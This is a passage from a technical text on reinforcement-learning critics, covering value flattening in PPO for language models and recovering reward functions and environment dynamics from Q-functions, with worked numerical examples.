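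The choice of target matters more. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Each response earned a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, with no discount. A sound training recipe should bring the reward close to 1 on such a small, solvable set, so a low reward points to a problem with the recipe.

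When the target used $\lambda = 0.99$, the critic's explained variance quickly rose to nearly 1, but policy training remained unstable. For a token (usually a word or part of one) 1,000 tokens before the end, the real outcome has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, in the target. The rest of the target is a weighted average of estimates the critic had already made for later tokens. A critic can predict that average almost perfectly even if it can't predict whether the answer will be right.

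Suppose a critic gives 0.2 to every token in half of the responses and 0.8 to every token in the other half, and half of the answers in each group are correct. Far from the end, the targets are also 0.2 and 0.8, so the explained variance is almost 1. But the gap between the real outcomes and the critic's estimates has a variance of 0.34, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance against the real outcomes is −0.36.

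Even a perfect critic doesn't reach an explained variance of 1 against real outcomes. If 0.2 and 0.8 were the true chances of success in the two groups, it would reach only 0.36, because the remaining variation is luck. A modest score against real outcomes can therefore be better evidence of accuracy than a score near 1 against bootstrapped targets.

Qi and colleagues then trained the critic on the final outcome alone and kept $\lambda = 0.99$ only for the actor's advantages. Training became more stable, and the explained variance, now measured against outcomes, fell to believable levels. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, they limited the critic's output to the reward range and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch. This critic's explained variance against outcomes was higher than the baseline critic's throughout training.

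An even simpler check led to the limit on the output. With the usual unbounded output layer, the critic had predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no response could earn. You can run this check on any critic without playing any episodes. If the training rewards, including bonuses, lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the task never ends, any estimate below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or above $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ must be wrong.

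### Critics that flatten values

A critic's estimates can also be right on average over an episode without tracking how the true value changes during it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening. Their controlled example is FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole, while slipping at random on the ice. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 if it falls or reaches the limit of 8,192 steps. The true value of a cell is the probability that the agent will reach the goal from there.

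When critics were trained on larger and larger grids with the same training settings, their value estimates became smoother, with less contrast between neighbouring cells and larger errors. The true values of neighbouring cells can differ sharply, since one may lie beside a hole and another on a safe path.

They relate flattening partly to the loss. With no discount and $\lambda = 1$, every state in an episode has the same target, the final reward *R*. For *T* estimates $v_t$ with average $\bar v$, the loss for that episode splits into two parts:

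$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation in the estimates within an episode, whether or not the variation is correct.

This penalty doesn't make flat values optimal. Suppose that every episode starts with a 50% chance of success, and the next state has a chance of either 90% or 10%. An episode that passes through the 10% state and still succeeds has a loss of 0.53 under the true values and 0.25 under a flat estimate of 0.5. But such episodes are rare, and over all episodes the true values have an average loss of 0.17, against 0.25 for the flat estimate. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic should learn the true values. The larger FrozenLake grids had the same training settings as the smaller ones, so undertraining may explain part of the flattening.

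Li and colleagues suggest a second cause, which applies to language models in particular. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so their training updates are nearly identical and push their estimates in the same direction.

To measure the effect there, Li and colleagues took 64 responses to mathematics problems and checked 19 intermediate points in each. From every point they ran 128 continuations, then added batches of 64 until the 95% margin was at most 4 percentage points or the total reached 256. For a point with an even chance of success, 256 continuations still leave a margin of about 6 percentage points, so small changes between points are uncertain. Many of the measured changes were much larger, but the critic's estimates barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As training continued, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its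 estimates varied less within each response.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long responses. The mean squared error of the estimates within responses fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but by only 2 points for a model with 8 billion.

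The evidence on the cause is mixed. Three randomly placed points scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary training, even though they reduce the variance penalty in the same way. The spacing of the points seems to matter more than their number, which better fits the explanation based on similar neighbours.

### Errors that shift the level and errors that change comparisons

Two critics with the same average error can be useful for different purposes. Suppose three successive states have true values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. One critic estimates 0.4 for all three, and another estimates 0.345, 0.645 and 0.945. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.06. The first critic gets the average value right but gives no information about the differences between states, while the second gets every difference right but overestimates each value by 0.245.

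| Error | Ranking of states | Ranking of actions within a state |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount everywhere | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The same positive factor everywhere | Unchanged, but differences have the wrong size | Unchanged, but differences have the wrong size |
| An amount that depends only on the state | Can change | Unchanged |
| An amount that depends on the action | Can change | Can change |
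| Flat values within each episode | Lost within episodes, kept between them | Lost where advantages come from differences in V |

A constant error in a state-value critic can still affect training when episodes end. If every estimate is 10 too high and the discount is 0.99, the TD error is 0.1 too low on an ordinary step. On a step that ends the episode, it is 10 too low, because there is no next-state estimate to offset the error in the current one. An actor that trains on these TD errors will tend to avoid ending the episode.

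Overestimation from maximising is rarely constant either. In the four-action example, the last state before an ending has no next estimate in its target, so its bias is zero. The bias *k* steps earlier is $10.2 \times (1 - 0.99^k)$, which is about 1 at 10 steps and 6.5 at 100. States far from the end are therefore overvalued relative to states near it.

Subtracting the average gap over all sampled states separates the two kinds of error in the check against returns. If little remains in each group, the estimates are mostly off by the same amount everywhere. Differences along an episode, which also matter when someone solves for the reward, can be tested directly by taking two states from the same episode and comparing the change in the critic's estimate with the change in the average return. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and there are 100 independent runs from each state, the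 standard error of the change in average return is about 1.4, so detecting a true difference of 1 takes many more runs than the check of a single state suggests.

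## Recovering the reward from the critic

The Bellman equation expresses a value through the reward, and you can rearrange it to express the reward through values:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The Q-value includes all the reward from this action onwards, and the second term removes everything after the first step, leaving the expected reward for the action itself.

A critic with a Q-output supplies the first term. The second term needs three more things:

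- the discount factor;
- the dynamics, or enough recorded transitions to average over the next states;
- the policy that the critic evaluates, because $V(s')$ is the average of the next Q-values for an on-policy critic and their maximum for a Q-learning critic.

For a soft critic, $V(s')$ also includes the entropy bonus. After a true ending, it is zero.

The short corridor has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and a discount of 0.9. The formula gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for the first state, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the second and 1 − 0 = 1 for the last, which are the true rewards. The formula recovers the reward the critic trained on, including any shaping, bonus or rescaling.

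With recorded transitions, averaging $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ over next states gives the expected reward, but its value for a single transition is generally not that transition's reward. On the icy step, where the episode ends either way, it is 0.81 after both a successful crossing and a slip, while the true rewards are 1 and 0. The average can also be noisy. If the values of the possible next states have a standard deviation of 10 and the discount is close to 1, the average over 100 recorded transitions still has a standard error of about 1.

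### A critic fits any world

If the reward is unknown, any discount fits a perfect critic, as an earlier section showed, and so do any dynamics. In matrix form, the reward for each state is

$$r = (I - \gamma P_\pi)V$$

Whichever transition matrix you insert, the resulting reward makes *V* the exact value function. The next table shows this for the corridor's three values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with a discount of 0.9.

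| Assumed dynamics | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Reward in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, 3 ends the episode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 leads to 2, 2 leads to 1, 1 ends the episode | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Every state ends the episode | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Every state leads back to itself forever | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the only reward is at the end of a path, and in the last, every state gives a small, steady reward. The critic is equally accurate in both cases.

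*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) proved that for a fixed policy, the soft Bellman equation pairs every Q-function with exactly one reward function. Even an untrained network is therefore an exact critic for some reward, so finding a reward that fits a critic exactly is not evidence that the critic learned anything or that the assumed dynamics and discount are right.

### What each object fixes

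*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a perfect Q-function or a perfect record of behaviour reveals about the reward when the dynamics and discount are known. In the table below, the rows for Q-functions and policies come from its theorems, and the rows for *V* and the advantage follow from the Bellman equation.

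| What you have | What it fixes | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| *V* for a known policy | The policy's average reward in each state | How that average divides among the actions and next states |
| *Q*: on-policy, optimal or soft | The expected reward for each action in each state | How that expectation divides among the next states |
| Advantage for a known policy | The expected rewards, up to potential shaping | The same, plus one number per state |
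| Soft-optimal policy with a known temperature | The same as the advantage | The same as for the advantage |
| All the optimal policies | Which actions are best in each state | The same, plus how much worse the other actions are |

With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 expected rewards. A Q-function gives 400 equations, which determine all of them, while a state-value function gives only 100. The advantages in each state average to zero under the policy, so they give 3 independent numbers per state, or 300 in total, and the missing 100 are the state values.

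At the two doors, a critic with only a V-output gives 0.81, the average reward of a policy that opens the rewarded door 81% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit this value, but so do rewards of 0.81 behind both doors. An optimal value function gives the best action's reward exactly and an upper limit for the others, since no action can be worth more than $V^*(s)$.

The advantages at the doors are +0.19 and −0.81. To turn advantages into rewards, you have to choose a value *v* for every state:

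$$r(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The rewards are 1 and 0 if *v* = 0.81, and 0.19 and −0.81 if *v* = 0. Any other choice of *v* also reproduces the advantages, and the last two terms have the form of potential shaping.

An optimal policy constrains the reward far less than a critic does. By a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the policy stays optimal if you assign each state any value, give the optimal actions the rewards that satisfy the Bellman equation for those values, and give every other action any reward lower than the one that would satisfy it. In a task that never ends, any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others.

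### Rewards that depend on the outcome

Even with a Q-function, more than one reward function can fit. The choice between them doesn't affect any value in the critic's own environment, but it matters when the dynamics change. On the icy step, the success reward *x* and the slip reward *y* only have to satisfy 0.81*x* + 0.19*y* = 0.81. The true rewards, 1 for crossing and 0 for slipping, satisfy this equation, and so do rewards of 0 for crossing and about 4.26 for slipping. If someone sands the ice so that every crossing succeeds, the first reward function gives a value of 1 and the second gives 0.

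Skalse and colleagues proved that if a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones at some state and action, then for any number you choose, some reward function fits the old Q-function exactly and has that number as its expected reward there in the new environment. So a perfect Q-function from a simulator doesn't determine what the agent should do on a real robot whose dynamics differ slightly. The result relies on rewards that may depend on the next state. If the designer's reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-function determines it completely.

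More data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second critic was trained with the same reward on rougher ice, where only half the crossings succeed, and learned a value of 0.5. This gives a second equation, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, and solving it together with the first gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.

Comparisons between pieces of behaviour can determine the reward more fully than a Q-function can. If a person compares short fragments, down to single transitions, and their error rate depends in a known way on the difference in return, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. This result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes, because a person who never made any would reveal the order of the returns but not the sizes of the differences.

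### Combining the critic with the policy

A soft value function and a soft-optimal policy together fix the expected rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action. With $\alpha$ for the temperature, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

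At $\alpha$ = 0.69, the best soft policy at the two doors opens the rewarded one 81% of the time and has a soft value of 1.15. The formula then gives 0.69 × ln 0.81 + 1.15 ≈ 1 for the rewarded door and 0.69 × ln 0.19 + 1.15 ≈ 0 for the other.

Without the critic, the observer can choose any *v*, and Cao and colleagues proved that each choice gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. Setting *v* to zero everywhere leaves $r = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the agent already takes more often. A reward of this form can explain any policy that gives each action some probability, and an agent with this reward doesn't need to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour make a similar assumption without stating it.

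The critic therefore supplies information about the reward that the behaviour alone lacks. However, the formula requires a policy that is optimal for the soft objective, and an actor in the middle of training isn't optimal. With an ordinary PPO actor and critic, for example, the formula would give wrong rewards even if the critic were perfect.

### Behaviour in two environments

An observer without a critic can sometimes work out the values by watching two agents that have the same reward but act under different discounts or dynamics. Each agent's behavior gives a formula for the reward in terms of that agent's unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations in those values.

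Take a world with two states, A and B, where the agent can stay or switch. Two agents have the same reward and temperature but different discounts, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Combining their equations for staying and switching gives

$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\big[v_1(A) - v_1(B)\big] = K$$

where $v_1$ is the first agent's value function and *K* contains only the discounts, the temperature and the two agents' choice probabilities. The observer can divide by $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, find the difference in value between the states, and so find the reward up to a constant. Behaviour alone can't reveal that constant, since it never affects the choices in an endless task.

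This division also multiplies any error in the estimated choice probabilities, by 100 if the discounts are 0.99 and 0.98. Cao and colleagues similarly note that, in the general case, the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action *a* in the two environments, with *n* states and *k* actions. The two agents' behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant exactly when

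$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

There are 2*n* unknown values, which can be determined at best up to a constant. If only the discounts differ, the result of the test depends on how differently the actions move the agent. At the two doors, both actions end the episode, so a second discount adds no information.

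The test is fragile because a tiny error in an estimated transition probability can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition for estimated dynamics. They also show that it helps to assume the reward is a combination of a few known features.

If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, a reward for rain doesn't affect any choice, because no action can bring rain. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward then can't be identified from behaviour, even up to a constant, however many agents are observed. A critic would still reflect the reward for rain, since its estimates would rise when rain was on the way.

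Observing an agent as it approaches a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. The agent's policy changes as the deadline nears while its reward stays the same, so each time step provides a new observation. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these observations determine the reward up to a constant when the final reward is known. In an environment without randomness, they do so if the agent can stay in its starting state, it can reach every other state within *d* steps, and the deadline is at least *d* + 1 steps away.

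### What a wrong discount does to the reward

Suppose a critic trained with discount $\gamma$, and someone solves for the reward with $\gamma'$. Substituting $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ gives the recovered reward $\hat r$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (\gamma - \gamma')\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

In the first state of the short corridor, *Q* is 0.81, the next state's value is 0.9 and the true discount is 0.9, so the true reward is 0. With an incorrect discount of 0.8, the formula gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09. This error is proportional to the value of the next state, so it looks like a bonus for making progress towards the goal.

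Assuming too high a discount factor has the opposite effect. With a factor of 1, meaning no discounting, the same corridor appears to have rewards of −0.09, −0.1 and 1. A reader would conclude that the designer penalised each step, though the only reward is at the end.

Using the wrong discount distorts the recovered reward more when the horizon is long. A robot that earns 1 per step at a discount of 0.99 has a value of 100 in every state. Solving for the reward with 0.98 instead adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to each recovered reward, which doubles it. A mistake about episode endings also distorts the recovered reward. The earlier critic treated a 1,000-step limit as an ending and learned a value of about 91, so solving with 0.99 gives a reward of 0.91 per step instead of 1.

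You can check the assumed discounts if the critic has several outputs, trained at different discounts on the same policy and reward, but not if it has only one. To do this, you solve for the reward separately with each output. The answers should agree, and errors in the assumed discounts will usually make them differ, because each error adds a term to the recovered reward that is proportional to that output's own values.

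### What a wrong policy does to the reward

An error in the assumed policy enters through the value of the next state. If the critic evaluates $\pi$ and the reader averages its Q-values under $\pi'$, then

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \big(\pi(a' \mid s') - \pi'(a' \mid s')\big)\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The sum is the difference between the next state's value under the right policy and its value under the wrong one.

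Suppose the step before the two doors has no reward and the discount is 0.9. A SARSA critic whose policy opens the rewarded door 81% of the time learns a Q-value of 0.73 for that step. A reader who mistakes it for a Q-learning critic subtracts the discounted maximum at the doors, 0.9 × 1, and gets a reward of 0.73 − 0.9 = −0.17 instead of 0. The reverse mistake, subtracting the discounted average under the 81% policy from a Q-learning critic's value, gives 0.9 − 0.73 = +0.17.

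In the cliff grid, the square above the last cliff square is worth about −5.6 to an agent that walks along the edge and makes random moves 10% of the time, while the best action there has a Q-value of about −2. Solving with the maximum gives a reward of about −4.6 for stepping onto that square, where the true reward is −1. The extra penalty of 3.6 is the expected loss from the agent's own random moves, but it could be mistaken for a penalty the designer put on walking near the cliff.

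Overlooking the entropy bonus causes a similar error. A soft critic with a temperature of 0.2 learns a Q-value of 0.82 for the empty step. Subtracting the value of the doors without their bonus leaves an apparent reward of about 0.09 for moving to a place where the agent acts randomly.

### Small value errors become large reward errors

Even with the right discount and policy, the formula subtracts two large numbers to find a small one. The robot that earns 1 per step has values near 100. If *Q* is 1% too high and *V* is 1% too low, the recovered reward is

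$$101 - 0.99 \times 99 \approx 2.99$$

The error of about 2 is twice the true reward. If both estimates are 1% too high, the recovered reward is 101 − 0.99 × 101 = 1.01, which is almost right. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the recovered reward has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

The error in the recovered reward therefore depends on how much the value error changes from one state to the next. It is the Bellman error from the previous section, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of the values but the right thing to measure when recovering the reward.

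The critic with the more accurate values can be the worse one for recovering the reward. On the noisiest Humanoid data in the experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, fitted Q-evaluation gave more accurate values than minimising the Bellman error directly. But solving for the reward with the fitted Q-evaluation critic would give a typical error of about 22 per step, compared with about 0.26 for the other critic.

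A reader can trade detail for accuracy by recovering the total reward over a stretch of play:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}\big] = V(s_0) - \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_n)\big]$$

The expectation is over trajectories under the critic's policy. For the same robot, the discounted total over 50 steps is about 39.5. Errors of 1% with opposite signs in the two value estimates change this total by about 1.6, or 4%, but change the reward recovered for a single step by 200%. The total shows roughly how much reward the robot earned over the 50 steps, but not at which steps.

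### Inverse Q-learning

Several algorithms use the same rearrangement to infer rewards from demonstrations. They have no trained critic, so they first build a Q-function from the expert's choices.

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, assume that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference between two Q-values is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For each action, the algorithm subtracts the discounted best value of the next state from the log-probability:

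$$\eta_a = \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The difference between two actions' rewards equals the difference between their $\eta$ values. If a task has endings and no loops, the algorithm can work in a single backward pass from the final states. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation until the values converge.

For *n* actions, the linear system in each state has rank *n* − 1, as the proof in the appendix shows, so adding a constant to all the rewards in a state gives another solution. The main text's claim that the method can recover the expert's true reward is therefore too strong. The method recovers one of the many rewards that produce the same choices. The scale of the recovered reward also depends on the assumed temperature of 1. At the two doors, the method would find a difference in reward of ln(0.81/0.19) ≈ 1.45, where the true difference is 1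 and the true temperature is 0.69.

Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects, where each move goes in a random direction 30% of the time. They compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that solves the whole task again each time it adjusts the reward. All methods learned from 1.7 million transitions. They measured how much value, under the true reward, a policy loses if it is optimal for the learned reward.

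| Method | Lost value | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration (uses the known dynamics) | 0.09 | 1.8 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning (uses sampled transitions) | 1.47 | 21 minutes |
| Maximum entropy | 11.58 | 8.1 hours |
| Maximum entropy with one planning step per adjustment | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The advantage depended on having plenty of data, since a neural-network version of the maximum entropy method did better when there were 256 or fewer demonstrations. The measure also doesn't reflect the free constants, because it depends only on the resulting policy.

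In a simulated motorway task, a related algorithm learned to change lanes from 50,000 recorded samples. An agent trained on the task's true reward did much worse after the same number of training iterations. Kalweit and colleagues attribute the difference to long-term information in the learned reward. If they are right, the learned reward is more useful for training because it contains more than the immediate reward. A shaped reward can also speed up learning, so faster learning isn't evidence that a method has recovered the original reward.

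### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn also fits a single soft Q-function to demonstrations. The Q-function determines the policy, because a soft-optimal agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the reward follows from $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Many Q-functions fit the same demonstrations, so training also includes a regularisation term on the reward. One version penalises large squared rewards, and another encourages rewards that vary smoothly.

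On the one-legged Hopper robot, Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards. They don't specify in the main text whether the comparison covers single steps or whole episodes. Independent errors partly cancel when rewards are summed, so over 1,000 steps the relative error shrinks by a factor of about 32. Potential shaping also cancels out over an episode, apart from a term that depends on the starting state. Episode totals could therefore match almost perfectly even if the rewards for individual steps were quite different. The correlation is also unaffected by the overall scale of the rewards or by a constant added to all of them.

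Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one can't simply reuse them in another environment.

### Recovering the reward without a loop

Most methods for inferring rewards alternate between adjusting the reward and improving a policy for it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by training each component once, in sequence.

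The first component is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. These corrections indicate the direction in which a small change would make the action more typical of the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, the Q-value rises fastest in that same direction, so the algorithm can train a Q-network to have the right slope with respect to the action. It then fits a soft value function to this Q-network.

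A slope doesn't determine a height. Adding any number *b*(*s*) to all the Q-values in a state leaves the slope unchanged, which is the same free number per state as in the advantage row of the table. Chen and colleagues train another network to choose this offset by minimising the average square of the reward it implies,

$$\hat Q(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\big(\hat V(s') + b(s')\big)$$

plus a small penalty on the offset itself. They also push the Q-values of states that end the task towards zero, which is their correct value. With the offset in place, they refit the value function and train a reward network on $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$.

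The squared penalty settles the ambiguity by convention. In the two-door example, the behaviour fixes the difference between the rewards at 1, if the temperature is known. Of all the pairs with that difference, the penalty selects 0.19 and −0.81, whose squares have the smallest average under the policy. These are the advantages, whereas the true rewards are 1 and 0. The anchor at the endings is better grounded, because no reward follows an ending, whatever the expert was doing.

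Chen and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same individual states and actions, in six maze and robot-manipulation tasks. Their method's average correlation was 0.77. The best rival averaged 0.69, and IQ-Learn averaged 0.53, below its 0.99 on Hopper. The tasks differ, so this doesn't contradict the earlier figure, but it suggests that a match on one robot is weak evidence of a match on others. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the method took between 0.43 and 1.87 hours per task, about two to three times faster than the fastest rival. The method's results got worse with fewer demonstrations.

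Performance also dropped on the tested tasks when Chen and colleagues removed the offset network. In theory, a different offset is only potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero at every terminal state. An uncalibrated Q-network doesn't meet this condition, which may explain part of the drop. A badly scaled reward can also slow an agent's learning.

Someone who already has a trained critic can skip most of this procedure, because the critic's values supply the offset. The last stage is still useful because fitting one reward network to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ over many recorded transitions averages over the next states and smooths out errors that vary from state to state. The fit doesn't remove errors that similar states share, or errors caused by a wrong discount or policy.

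## Recovering the environment's dynamics from the critic

Someone who knows the reward, the policy and the discount can try to solve the critic's Bellman equation for the dynamics. With a single reward function this usually fails, because many environments have exactly the same values.

### Many environments, one value function

In a maze without randomness, where reaching the goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a square whose shortest route to the goal takes $d+1$ moves has an optimal value of $\gamma^d$. All squares at the same distance therefore have the same value. At a discount of 0.9, a move with a Q-value of 0.656 leads to a square with a value of 0.729, since 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656. If five squares have that value, the Q-value doesn't show which of them the move leads to. Changing the move to lead to any other of the five would leave every optimal value the same.

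*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this ambiguity precisely. A model here is a reward function and a set of transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same under both models for every policy and function in those sets. The original maze and the rebuilt one are value equivalent with respect to the optimal policy and the optimal value function.

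Adding policies or functions to the sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models. With a known reward, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the class has dimension at most $|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 3 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 12 free parameters. Two such policies and two such functions leave at most 6 of them undetermined, and two policies and three functions determine the dynamics completely.

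The ambiguity is useful to a program with limited capacity, because the program can learn whichever equivalent model is simplest. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of this kind. AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, while MuZero searches with a network that takes an action and an internal code for the situation, and outputs the next code and a reward. Training pushes its predictions of rewards, values and moves towards the results of real play, but doesn't require the codes to describe real positions.

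He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested these models on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the discounted reward from the real environment. The predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even for MuZero's own behaviour. The errors were also larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, a model saved early in training misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later.

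He et al. then let the search try all actions evenly, without the learned move probabilities that normally guide it, and evaluated positions by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some degree, but much less well than the same search in the real environment. They suggest that the learned move probabilities normally keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. MuZero's values and model can therefore support good play without accurately predicting what would happen under a different policy.

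### One equation per goal

Training one agent on many reward functions narrows the range of dynamics consistent with its critic. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the critic and the actor take a goal as an extra input, and each goal *g* has its own reward function $r_g$. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) shows when such an agent's Q-values determine the dynamics and how to extract the dynamics from them.

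In their setting, the reward depends on the state the agent lands in. For each goal and each possible next state, the reader first computes what landing there is worth:

$$M(g,s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

The value $V_g(s')$ is the average of the critic's Q-values in *s'* under the policy for that goal, so every entry comes from known quantities. The Bellman equation then states that a Q-value is the average of these entries, weighted by the unknown transition probabilities. Stacking the goals gives a linear system for each state and action:

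$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

Here *M* has one row per goal and one column per state, $P(s,a)$ lists the probability of landing in each state, and $Q(s,a)$ lists the Q-value for each goal.

Letcher and colleagues solve the system with a method they call P-learning. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment. P-learning leaves the Q-values alone and adjusts a guess about the environment until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. With a table of probabilities, the update is

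$$P_{n+1} = P_n - \alpha M^\top (M P_n - Q)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The target doesn't move during training, as it does in Q-learning, so this is ordinary regression. For large state spaces a neural network represents the dynamics, and the algorithm samples next states from that network, so it needs no recorded transitions.

Their first theorem gives the result exactly. If $\alpha$ is positive and below 2 divided by the square of the largest singular value of *M*, the updates converge to

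$$P_\infty = M^+Q + (I - M^+M)\,P_0$$

where $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of *M*, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the initial guess $P_0$ that no goal's Q-values can correct. It vanishes when the columns of *M* are linearly independent, which Letcher and colleagues call full rank. Otherwise, the answer depends partly on where the algorithm started.

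### Three states by hand

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with one action in each and a discount of 0.5. From A the agent stays in A with probability 0.4, moves to B with probability 0.4 and moves to C with probability 0.2. Once in B or C, it stays there forever. The reader knows the reward and the discount and wants to recover the three probabilities from A.

Start with a single goal, which pays 1 on every step that lands in B. An agent in B earns 1 forever, so B is worth 2, and C is worth 0. The value *V* of A satisfies $V = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.5V$, which gives 1. Landing in A is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, landing in B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and landing in C is worth 0. The system has one equation:

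$$0.5\,p_A + 2\,p_B + 0\,p_C = 1$$

Many sets of probabilities satisfy it.

| | Stay in A | Move to B | Move to C | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Alternative 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

P-learning's result depends on the starting guess. Starting from a probability of a third for every state, it ends at about 0.35, 0.41 and 0.33. Starting from certainty that the agent moves to C, it ends at about 0.12, 0.47 and 1. The entry for C never changes from its initial guess because C's column in *M* is zero. Neither set of estimates adds up to 1, which the basic update doesn't enforce, though Letcher and colleagues also give a version that keeps the probabilities valid.

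Now add a goal that pays for landing in A and another that pays for landing in C. The same calculation gives three equations, for goals A, B and C in turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 2 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_A\\ p_B\\ p_C\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives $p_A = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. The second then gives $p_B = (1 - 0.2)/2 = 0.4$, and the third gives $p_C = (0.5 - 0.1)/2 = 0.2$. P-learning reaches these values from any starting guess. With the added constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, goals B and C alone would also have been enough.

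### How many goals are enough

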